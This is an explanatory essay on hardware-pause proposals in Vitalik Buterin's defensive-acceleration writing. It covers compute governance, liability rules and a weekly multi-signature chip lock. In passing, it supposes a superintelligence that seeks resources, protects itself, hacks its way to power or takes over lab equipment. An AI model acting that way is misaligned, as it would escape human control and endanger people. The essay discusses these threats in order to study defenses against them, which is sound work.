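# Hardware pauses as a fallback in defensive-acceleration writing, 2023 to 2026

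## What defensive acceleration and a hardware pause are

Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, is the view that technologies that favor defense and spread power should come sooner than those that favor attack or concentrate power. The name comes from an essay that the programmer Vitalik Buterin published in November 2023, which had no plan for slowing dangerous AI. In January 2025 Buterin described a fallback plan to temporarily cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99%, which would turn off most of the world's AI chips. By late 2026 he was also arguing for slower growth of data centers.

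Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, called the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high", but in the later passage, which Windows Central quoted, his goal is "the capability to reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years". These positions are partly compatible, because he already treated AI as an exception in 2023, under a heading that described it as fundamentally different from other technology, and the pause he had in mind is short and aimed at industrial machines. The question of who would control such a pause is still awkward for him, because he wants power spread widely.

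Buterin cofounded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record kept by many independent computers instead of a single company. Roberts (2026), in Fortune, dates the design to 2013 and describes Ethereum's long-standing promise as a global computer available to anyone. Buterin sees d/acc as an extension of the values behind Ethereum. Others have taken up the idea. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, interviewed him about which defensive technologies to speed up and whether human-level AI would favor attackers or defenders. In autumn 2024, Ethereum's developer conference gave d/acc its own day, with speakers from fields including biology and neurotechnology. People have also come to use the label more loosely, and Buterin remarks that some who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as offense. His essays are still the main texts, because in them he coined the term,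 worked out what it implies for AI, and then publicly changed his position.

### The order of inventions

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. A castle wall moves the balance toward defense because a small garrison can hold out behind it against a much larger army, which has to pay for a long siege. A cannon moves the balance back toward offense because a gun crew can knock down in weeks a wall that took years to build.

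Buterin uses "attack" broadly to mean anything people do against the interests of others that the others feel they must react to, which covers viruses, hacking and disinformation as well as armies. He thinks free and open forms of government do well where defense is easy, as in Switzerland, his standard example. Where attack is easy, he thinks disaster is always close, or someone takes over as protector and stays permanently. Castles are hard to fit into this view because they were good defensive technology but made their owners masters of everyone who needed shelter. In the January 2025 essay, he names Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region with a history close to anarchy, as his models, and rejects the medieval world of lords and castles.

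The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive predates d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He wrote that preventing a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach involving a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild could end humanity. Because people can still influence how fast each technology arrives and in what order, he proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

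Bostrom did not expect good ordering always to be enough. He imagined a laboratory that has just built a machine able to assemble structures atom by atom, while other laboratories are close behind and destructive uses are much easier to build than defenses against them. In this case he wanted regulation that would limit the machine's uses "temporarily but effectively" until countermeasures were in place, together with thorough monitoring and, against states that refused to join, force. Buterin's pause, proposed twenty-three years later for a different technology, follows the same logic of restricting a technology until defenses are ready.

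In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that it would help against other dangers and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. People who agree that protective technologies should come first can still disagree about which technologies are protective.

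Buterin adds a concern about who controls the protection. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) reads the founding essay as an account of what it means to take differential technology development seriously. He quotes Buterin's complaint about "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power. The "d" in d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained described as a strongly free-market faction that includes the investor Marc Andreessen.

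Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, considers what happens when defense, decentralization or acceleration is removed from the combination. Decentralized acceleration without concern for defense is close to e/acc. It may prevent a dictatorship by one group, but it leaves everyone exposed to attacks that take few resources. Defense without decentralization makes the center a source of risk. His example is the World Health Organization, which in his telling refused for years to accept that COVID spread through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the gains from growth. Standing still is also unstable, he argues, because whoever finds a respectable excuse to keep moving will get ahead. He grants that slowing down has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but thinks it cannot work forever.

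That last argument appears in the same essay that describes the pause. The two are consistent as long as the slowdown is temporary, which is how Buterin presents it. But while the half of Bostrom's idea that involves speeding up technologies like air filters and vaccines takes builders and money, the half that involves slowing down dangerous ones takes someone who can stop other people, and d/acc is in large part a distrust of anyone with that ability. This probably partly explains why the founding essay had much more to offer on speeding up protective technologies than on slowing down dangerous ones.

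### Why hardware is the point of control

Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data, and running a model means using it after training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, and nobody can recall them once they are out. The chips that provide compute are physical objects, so an authority can keep them from a particular buyer.

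They give four reasons why compute can be controlled. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they often need thousands of specialized chips in big data centers that draw a lot of power. Hardware is excludable, meaning that someone can deny a user access to it. It is also quantifiable, since officials can measure and verify how much computing power a site has. Finally, a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

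Set beside Bostrom's argument of 2002, this matters a good deal. He had limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Advanced AI, as companies now build it, needs such plants, so it falls outside the class of things that he thought nobody could stop. (It could move back into that class if better algorithms made large amounts of hardware unnecessary. Sastry and colleagues count algorithmic progress among the weaknesses of the whole approach.)

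Their list of possible tools includes changing the overall pace of AI progress, capping compute by physically limiting how chips connect to one another, enforcing rules remotely through the hardware, and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagree about which of these would be desirable. Buterin's design resembles the last two. According to Bitcoinist, the most powerful AI machines would need new signatures every week from several international bodies.

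Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute controls could centralize power, threaten privacy, push developers into evasion, and miss small specialized models that are dangerous but need little hardware. Among other safeguards, they recommend exempting small-scale computing. Buterin similarly limits his pause to industrial-scale hardware, meaning the AI chips made for data centers rather than those in laptops and phones. This protects ordinary users, but it also means that whatever people can do with small machines would continue during a pause.

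### A ban, a cap and a cut

People use "pause" and "slowdown" loosely, for policies with very different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's AI chips supply 100 units of compute today and that the total is on course to double every year.

A ban on training forbids developers from building models more powerful than today's. All 100 units stay on, the total can keep doubling, and the public keeps the models it has. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the podcast episode behind 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), says many people hear "slow down AI" and picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT. She says companies could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and customers could keep using today's systems exactly as before.

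A cap on growth limits how much hardware companies may add. If they may add 10 units a year, the world goes from 100 units to 120 in two years, instead of reaching 400. Existing machines stay on, and developers can train whatever they like on the ones they own.

The soft pause is a temporary cut in running hardware. Buterin's range runs from a 90% cut, which leaves 10% of the hardware running, to a 99% cut, which leaves 1%, a tenth as much. Data-center chips run existing models as well as train new ones, so a cut this deep would also affect customers, which a training ban need not do. But the chips still exist when the pause ends, and their owners can switch them back on.

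The three policies also need different kinds of enforcement. Inspectors can enforce a training ban only if they know what the chips are calculating. Counting chips and watching construction sites may be enough to enforce a cap. A cut requires either a control inside the hardware or somebody at each large site who can turn the hardware off.

Most advocates of these policies argue that AI development must leave enough time for safety work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues roughly that if each stage of development leaves too little time to make the next stage safe, the result is catastrophe. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly, though its plan concerns the pace of research. According to Axios, the group wants to slow the research timeline, force AI laboratories to be more transparent, and spread power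 across more companies and countries. The last aim resembles one of d/acc's.

Having the ability to pause AI development is also different from using it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The blogger Zvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later and had not called for a change of pace now. Buterin likewise wanted the world to have the capability to pause, and said he would turn to it if he became convinced that liability rules, which let people sue over harm from AI, were too weak.

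### What the time would be for

Buying time makes sense only if there is a goal to reach in that time. For d/acc, the goal is a defensive equilibrium, a lasting state in which widely held defenses keep attacks from being catastrophic without enforcement by a central power. Attacks still happen, but they fail or do damage that people can absorb.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines what defensive acceleration might look like in 2042. A new virus appears, and simulations suggest it could be five times as severe as COVID. Wastewater monitoring helped stop two earlier outbreaks at the start, but this virus spreads. Most buildings have good air filtration, and people carry pocket testers that receive an update once scientists have sequenced the virus. About 60% of people follow basic precautions, such as wearing a mask when the tester sounds and staying home after a positive result. The outbreak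 is over within two months.

An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number would normally be three and filtered air halved it to 1.5, masks and isolation would have to prevent only a little more than a third of the remaining infections. No single measure has to be perfect, and the epidemic can still shrink if four in ten people ignore the advice. The example is easy in one way, because a virus does not study the filters and redesign itself to get past them, as a human attacker or an AI system could do with an attack.

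Anyone who hopes for a world like this is relying on three separate claims, and it is possible to believe one while doubting the others:

1. A defensive equilibrium exists: some set of defenses that people could actually build and hold widely would keep attacks from being catastrophic.
2. The world can reach it in time, before AI or another technology makes a catastrophic attack easy.
3. It lasts, even as attackers and defenders both go on inventing.

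## 2023 and 2024: a mix of defensive technologies and no plan for slowing AI

Buterin first argued that defense can win in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. Fortune (2023) presented the roughly 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, who had defended technology and markets against what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Earlier that month, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin later named this as one of his reasons for writing. In the essay, he uses it as an example of badly arranged power, in which five people acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees sided with Altman and threatened to quit.

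### Why delay is costly and AI is an exception

Buterin's argument starts with the harm of delaying technology. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century, in rich and poor countries alike, that two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear only as dips in the upward trend. He concludes that slowing technology is risky by default. He thinks slowing even a single sector is risky, because sectors depend on one another.

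But he thinks newer technology fixes the problems older technology caused only when people decide to fix them. London had its Great Smog in 1952, and its air is now far cleaner. In 2014, smog in Chinese cities was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more, and by 2020 the air there often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. The direction of technology therefore matters to him as well as its speed. If companies simply follow profit, he expects them to build too much of some things and too little of others.

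People who dismiss worries about AI tend to put it in a class with the printing press and the airplane, where the pessimists turned out to be wrong. Buterin puts it in a much smaller class of events, such as humans overtaking monkeys, because AI may become a mind more capable than ours. He gives three reasons for concern:

- AI could kill everyone. Almost any goal gives a superintelligent system reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and humans are in the way of both. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of this at 5 to 10% on average.
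- Even a friendly superintelligence could leave humans as something like pets, with no real say over the future.
- AI could make dictatorship permanent. A ruler has always needed people to watch the population and to fight, and some of them refuse. Automated surveillance and robot armies would remove that check.

Buterin fears extinction, which is a reason to put someone in charge of AI, but he also fears that doing so could lead to permanent dictatorship. His d/acc program is an attempt to address both fears.

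He hopes defensive technology will make coercion less necessary. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if the internet is more secure, and nobody needs to go after the people who spread a disease if scientists can make vaccines faster. This offers an explanation for his observation about Switzerland, since people who can protect themselves don't have to agree on whom to punish.

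Buterin had already seen a decentralized community resist penalties. In an Ethereum program that divided money among projects according to how many people backed each one, some of the largest sums went to Twitter personalities whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding than at penalizing, and that even democratic organizations often leave penalties to a central board. Stopping an AI developer is a penalty in this sense, so by his own account, slowing AI is the kind of decision that decentralized institutions are least equipped to make.

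### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical and digital. Physical defense covers large things, such as buildings and power supplies, and small things, meaning biology. He divides digital defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defense where they can, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet, and info defense where they often can't, as when someone accuses a post of being misinformation.

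For large physical threats, Buterin thinks people undervalue resilient infrastructure compared with missile shields. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so a village with its own solar power and food would lose fewer people in the same attack. Such equipment is also nearly useless for attack. He is warier of weapons, even those built for a defensive war, because someone may use them in a very different conflict a year later.

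His leading example in biology is clean indoor air. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. If filters or ultraviolet light cleared particles from a room in a minute instead of an hour, he thought the 18 might fall to nine or less without anyone changing their behavior. Other measures would still have to prevent eight of every nine remaining infections, so he added early detection and vaccines that people could spray into their own noses. In the essay, he hopes that people worldwide could get access to protection within a month of the start of a pandemic. He guessed that many of the useful steps would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money, but nobody was taking them on the scale he wanted.

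Much of the essay's discussion of cyber defense concerns zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A passport holder could prove their citizenship without showing which citizen they are. Websites that face floods of fake visitors now block whole groups of users or make everyone solve puzzles. With these proofs, each person could instead get one anonymous identifier per site, which would be the same every time they generated it. An attacker who wanted a million accounts would then need a million real identities, while an honest visitor would give up almost no privacy.

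His example of info defense is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users attach explanatory notes to posts and vote on the notes. If the system simply counted votes, the larger political faction would decide which notes appear. Instead, an algorithm scores each note for helpfulness and political leaning, and each user for political leaning and how generously they vote, choosing the scores that best explain all the votes together. When a note and a user lean the same way, the algorithm predicts an upvote, so the vote is weak evidence of the note's quality. Notes appear when they score well for helpfulness after this adjustment. For example, when the novelist Stephen King posted that COVID was killing more than 1,000 people a day, a note that met this standard explained that the figure was for a month.

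This makes manipulation harder, though not impossible, because a thousand allies who always vote together count for less than a few people who usually disagree but agree on a note. By 2024, Buterin was reporting complaints that notes about the war in Gaza came a day late, after readers had made up their minds, and that large numbers of pro-Russian accounts were voting notes down.

### What the essay proposes for superintelligence

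After discussing these four fields, Buterin admits that he has not yet dealt with superintelligent AI. He then considers a single international project, a world of many competing AIs, and humans merging with AI.

The single project would be a multinational consortium that builds the most advanced AI on everyone's behalf. He thinks that if it succeeded, it would naturally become a minimal world government. A related idea is the "pivotal act", in which developers build an AI to do one thing that makes the world safer and then stop. His main practical objection is that people do not trust any institution with this much power, and he cites polls as evidence.

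Buterin ran the polls on three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. Respondents chose between giving that entity a ten-year head start on advanced AI and delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, and in seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin notes that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result makes up for it. A uniform result doesn't correct for sampling bias, though, and the respondents were presumably in large part his own followers. The polls also left out open competition, which people who prefer delay to monopoly may prefer to both.

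Based on this result, he asks whether agreements that ban extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medical uses, might be more popular with the public than licensing schemes that restrict AI to a few companies. He suggests the ban could be combined with a requirement to make all permitted models open source, which would reduce the profit motive and give people more equal access. This is the closest the essay comes to a plan for slowing AI, but he does not say who would enforce the ban, which research it would cover, or what would trigger it.

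He calls a world of many competing AIs "polytheistic". It would avoid a monopoly, but he doubts that it would last. Ethereum developers have tried to keep any one program from running most of the network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%. That took constant effort by people who wanted it to happen, and AIs that improve themselves might diverge much faster. In the interview, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a system with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead, but if the growth rate rises with capability, the lead widens. For example, if each AI multiplies its capability in each round by a factor proportional to its current capability, a 10% lead becomes 21% after one round, 46% after two and 114% after three. He adds that even if the balance held, humans could still end up as pets.

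Buterin would prefer that humans merge with AI. This would begin with tools that let a person and an AI correct each other's work, continue with brain-computer interfaces, and might end with people uploading their minds. He thinks this would keep humans in charge and give developers something to build, whereas the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, was doubtful, and said that someone who wanted to cross the Atlantic as fast as possible would not build the plane around a bird. Buterin replied that intelligence is different because so much of it consists of dealing with other people, which humans evolved to do, and that AI models learn from human writing anyway. He conceded that competition might eventually eliminate the human part.

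He argues that such a path is needed because someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group working on laptops with individual graphics chips. So in 2023 he already thought that control over computing could at best delay superintelligence. Still, he tells libertarian readers that d/acc accepts some government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

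### Whether AI favors attackers

80,000 Hours published the interview in July 2024, about four months after recording it. By then, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First was recruiting founders for a defensive-acceleration program. Much of the interview was about whether AI itself favors offense or defense.

Buterin was most hopeful about software. If attackers and defenders both had a program that could find any bug, developers could run it and fix their code before release, leaving attackers nothing to find. Defenders would have the advantage because they go first and can change the thing under attack. Wiblin pointed out that this doesn't apply to human bodies, because if an AI finds a weakness in our biology, nobody can send a fix to eight billion people. Buterin agreed that biology was harder to predict, since both sides can make sudden advances. Very good air cleaning might limit how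 far any disease could spread, but it would do little against a weapon that did not work like a disease, such as advanced nanotechnology.

Wiblin then put to Buterin an argument from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had responded to the essay. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction at once, and if even one direction strongly favors attack, that could cause extinction. Buterin replied that "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains", and that this had happened many times. Cannons made castles obsolete, he said, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

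Without this compensation claim, d/acc would have to succeed in every field. Neither man worked out how compensation would happen, and critics soon objected that secure computers do not protect anyone from a biological virus. Whether they do depends on whether the attacker needs to hack anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past computer defenses and a 50% chance of getting past biological ones. If the attacker must hack a laboratory before spreading a pathogen, the plan succeeds 0.5% of the time, and good cybersecurity has made up for poor biosecurity. If the attacker can make the pathogen without hacking anyone, the plan succeeds 50% of the time and cybersecurity does not help.

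Buterin's best example has the first structure. He said that if we fix cybersecurity, we rule out every disaster in which a superintelligence has to hack its way to power. Dai's worry has the second structure, because an AI that can explore every field can pick the one with the weakest defense. I think compensation fails against an attacker who is free to choose the field.

 

The historical example of cannons and castles also doesn't show that better defense in one field makes up for weaker defense in another, because both belong to the same field. Buterin's own essay classes nuclear weapons as favoring offense, and states have mostly lived with them by threatening retaliation rather than by being able to stop an attack. The idea has spread anyway. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a later forum post, calls Buterin's agenda the "most canonical form" of the goal of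 making defense dominant.

He was more careful about timing. He said the technology might end up fairly good for defense, but that getting there is dangerous because each sudden jump breaks arrangements that relied on the old limits and tempts people to take chances. If he is right, humanity could fail to reach a defensive equilibrium even if one exists.

### Repairs that came after the damage

Another early objection is that a first failure with superintelligence, unlike smog or the thinning of the ozone layer, might leave nobody to repair the damage. London cleaned its air only after smog had harmed its residents, and governments acted only after the ozone layer had thinned, but most people survived and could learn from the damage.

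Buterin had already granted the objection's main point in the essay, where he says that other catastrophes would leave some survivors but a hostile superintelligence might not. The objection is therefore consistent with his view of AI, but it removes his best historical evidence in the case where he most needs it. His answer has to be that people can build defenses in advance, and for some threats they can. An air filter, for example, works against a germ that nobody has seen before. It is much harder to name an equivalent defense against a superintelligence whose methods nobody can predict.

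The ozone case is also an odd fit for a program about building things. Countries saved the ozone layer largely by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and two days after the essay came out, Nielsen listed those chemicals among the technologies that people were right to give up. The essay proposed no comparable agreement for AI.

Buterin mentioned other complaints. People had asked who would pay for all this, and whether it would help if superintelligence was five years away, a problem he returned to in January 2025. He also worried about relabeling, saying that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, perhaps 10% of the response is a change in behavior and 90% is people redescribing what they were already doing.

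### What he said about pausing in 2024

In the interview, Buterin raised serious objections to a pause but explicitly left the option open.

His main objection was that a body able to stop people from building an AI just short of the lethal kind would need enormous power, because such an AI would be worth trillions of dollars or might let a country take over the world. He thought this body would amount to something like a global government, and that factions would fight to control it and use it against other technologies. He gave the example of genetically engineering people to be more intelligent, which he favors and many others would like to ban.

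He also asked what the time gained by a pause would be used for, since any delay would eventually end because, with enough progress, even a laptop could run a superintelligence. His question is more a condition for a pause than an argument against one, and d/acc is partly his attempt to meet that condition.

Everyone may die if governments act too late, but if they act too early, they seem to be raising a false alarm and turn the public against them. Buterin liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to learn how to test AI models while regulating little, so that it could act competently later. He admitted that nobody knew whether a clear warning would come.

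Buterin's estimate of the danger probably made him less inclined to hurry. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 10%. By the time of the interview he had lowered it to 8 or 9%, mainly because progress seemed to him to have slowed over the previous year. Wiblin called a figure in this range almost maximally inconvenient, because the case for going fast would be obvious at one in 10,000 and the case for a drastic change would be obvious at one in two. Buterin agreed and compared the situation to COVID, which was bad enough to demand a response but mild enough that people fought over what to do.

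Near the end, he said he was "totally open" to learning over the next decade that some sectors have to slow down, in addition to all the defensive work. He did not want people to assume that this would happen or that it never would, and he did not offer a plan for it.

Some parts of his later proposal had already come up. He suggested that any regulation should exempt AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. While explaining the idea of a pivotal act, he imagined an AI that would complete the whole d/acc program and "burn every chip farm to give us a couple more decades". He was illustrating other people's theory, not endorsing it, but the example combines defensive technology with an attack on the hardware supply.

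He most wanted any restriction to have a bright line, so that people could trust it to prevent catastrophe without being used for other purposes. Such a line had been possible for nuclear weapons, where inspectors got intrusive powers that applied only to those weapons, and he thought this had worked well. He did not know what the equivalent would be for advanced AI.

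## January 2025: a pause button for the world's AI hardware

In the year after *My techno-optimism*, the objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was about three years away, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that. The world could concentrate on building good defenses if strong AI were fifty years away, but six years is very little time to put air filters in the world's buildings and replace its insecure software. They argued that speeding up good technology would therefore not be enough, and that governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology with regulations strong enough to upset powerful people.

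Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, his follow-up essay of 5 January, admitted that for slowing dangerous AI he had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He asked which regulations he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and strong AI may be five years off. He did not claim to know that we live in that world, and later in the essay he wrote that superintelligence could take five years or fifty. Zvi, reviewing the essay that month in *AI #99*, thought the inconvenient scenario was already the baseline.

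### What he disliked about existing proposals

The main AI regulation debated in the United States in 2024 was SB-1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. It required developers to test these models for safety before release and made them liable if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. He objected instead that its drafters had fitted the rules to the AI of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for only $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to use.

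He also worried about militaries. He thought they were the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence ended in disaster, because they are willing to do frightening things and they make mistakes. By default, a government that passes a safety law will exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

Zvi disagreed with much of this. He did not expect armed forces to train their own frontier models soon, and he saw no reason to assume that they would escape the rules. He also thought DeepSeek's low costs showed that SB-1047 did not go far enough. Buterin did not want to give up on rules either. He used both worries to describe a good rule, which would keep working as the technology changes and be hard for militaries to escape.

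### Liability as the first choice

His first choice was liability. A court can make someone pay for damage without having predicted how the AI would work or what it would cost to train, so liability addresses his first worry well.

Of the several groups that courts could hold liable, Buterin preferred to start with users, because they decide what an AI does. He thought this would push companies toward AI that extends a person's abilities and responds regularly to what the person wants. A business that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes would be less willing to leave it running unattended for a month. User liability also gives companies less reason to close their code or check everyone's identity. The standard objection is that users may be anonymous or too poor to pay. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI developer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products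 that don't get their customers sued. But he granted that somebody with money has to have a reason to be careful, so he was willing to make developers and deployers (the companies that offer AI as a service) liable too.

Buterin suggested a "tax" on control for developers. They could freely build things they do not control, but anyone who kept control would have to use part of it, say 20%, for society's purposes. Zvi called this backwards, because it rewards a developer for releasing a dangerous system that nobody can take back. The two seem to mean different things by control. Buterin worries about a company's power over other people, which shrinks when anyone can run its model, while Zvi worries about whether anybody can still stop the model. Since the question was what to do if AI risk is high, Zvi's meaning matters more here. Buterin's partial defense is that he expects the most powerful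 models to stay closed anyway.

He also proposed making the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI hacked a laboratory's DNA synthesizer to make a pathogen, the laboratory would have to pay. This is the version closest to d/acc, because it gives everyone who owns a computer or a biology lab a reason to buy better defenses. Zvi admitted that the incentive works, but compared it to going after people whose computers had caught a virus. He expected owners would have to buy insurance, and insurers might then require them to install AI systems to watch for takeovers.

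Liability has a more basic weakness with very large harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payout is at most $100 million, and it has only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody can sue. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap for smaller disasters. Zvi concluded that liability "simply doesn't properly handle catastrophic and existential risks".

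### The condition on the pause

Buterin writes that he would go for a hardware pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. Much of the coverage dropped this condition. Windows Central presented the pause as an unconditional proposal, and Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he had proposed it as a replacement for the race to AGI.

Whether to build the capability depends on whether liability is strong enough. Using it is a separate decision, and for that he was waiting for warning signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to act in ways that risked catastrophe. He did not say what evidence would settle either question.

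Zvi thought the first was already settled, writing that since liability isn't muscular enough, "here we are". Buterin's own premises support this. He says that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and others above the law, and that militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. If both are true, liability, his first choice, does not address the danger he considers most likely, and it is hard to see what further evidence he needed.

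Waiting is also risky, because the hardware has to be in place before anyone can use it. A government that becomes convinced only during an emergency will be too late to install it. Buterin recognized this when he answered a critic who called the pause naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, he replied that enforcement in hardware means people make the critical decisions before the high-risk period begins. Deciding early is an advantage of the design, but it makes "only if I am convinced" an awkward position to hold for long.

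By December 2025, Buterin seems to have begun recommending that people build the pause button. In response to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers, he argued that policymakers and engineers should work on a pause button instead of slowing AI right away, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025). He still wanted to use it only if the risks became more acute.

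### How the signatures would work

The simpler ways of preparing for a pause that Buterin cites are to register AI hardware and verify where it is. He then sketches a more advanced version that relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In his version, the scheme would run roughly as follows:

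1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into every industrial-scale AI machine, and the chip stores the public keys of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies has no military affiliation.
2. Each week, every body that is content for AI to continue signs a message for that week.
3. The chip checks the signatures. If all three are valid, the machine runs for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the machine stops.

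Other researchers had already designed locks like this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator signs a license that gives each chip an allowance of computing work, and the chip halts when it has used up the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a license can also carry the identification number of the one device it is for. The regulator could then cut off a smuggler without affecting a hospital, but it could equally use this control to cut off rivals while sparing friends.

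Buterin wanted to rule that out, so his signatures are device-independent. The weekly message does not mention any particular machine, so a message that works on one works on all of them. The bodies could still cheat by privately giving their signatures to a favored army while telling everyone else that they had refused to sign. This is presumably why he adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The army's machines would then run only if the signatures were public, and everyone else could use them too.

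The bodies can't authorize some machines and not others, so if they stop signing, every machine with the lock stops. The 90 to 99% in Buterin's proposal must therefore be the share of the world's compute that sits in locked machines, rather than a level someone chooses when the pause begins. Consumer devices, older machines and hidden ones would make up the rest.

That share would take years to build up, because he describes adding the lock to hardware as it is manufactured. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, all new machines have the lock, and nobody retires the old ones. After one year, half the stock has no lock, and after two years a quarter. A refusal to sign would cut compute by 90% after a little over three years, and by 99% after between six and seven. The critics who influenced Buterin thought superintelligence might be six years away. Adding the lock to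 machines that people already own would be faster. The 2024 licensing design was intended to do this, with companies able to deploy it within a year, ideally through an update to chips already sold.

### One refusal out of three

When all three bodies have to sign, any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI hardware by withholding its signature, and the other two can't overrule it.

The usual alternative is a two-of-three rule, under which the machines run as long as any two bodies sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study of chips that can enforce rules on their own use, mentions a still looser arrangement in which a license from any one of several governments is enough. To illustrate how much the choice matters with invented numbers, suppose each body independently has a 60% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency and a 5% chance in a false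 alarm.

| Rule | What stops the machines | Chance of a stop in a real emergency | Chance of a stop in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | Any one body refuses | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three must sign | Any two bodies refuse | 65% | 0.7% |
| One signature is enough | All three bodies refuse | 22% | 0.01% |

Buterin's rule makes a pause likely even when each body is only slightly more inclined to stop than to continue. It also produces about twenty times as many false alarms as a two-of-three rule. That's a reasonable trade if a missed emergency could kill everyone and a mistaken pause means a few weeks of lost business, since the machines stay intact and restart once the missing body signs. The trade looks worse if a body refuses to sign for months to get something it wants.

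The assumption that the three bodies are independent also matters. If the same few governments controlled all three, the bodies would tend to sign or refuse together, and having three of them would add little.

Unanimity also lets the non-military body stop the machines on its own. Under a two-of-three rule, two bodies with military ties could keep them running over its objection. For someone who thinks militaries are the main danger, giving the non-military body that power is a strong reason to accept the extra false alarms.

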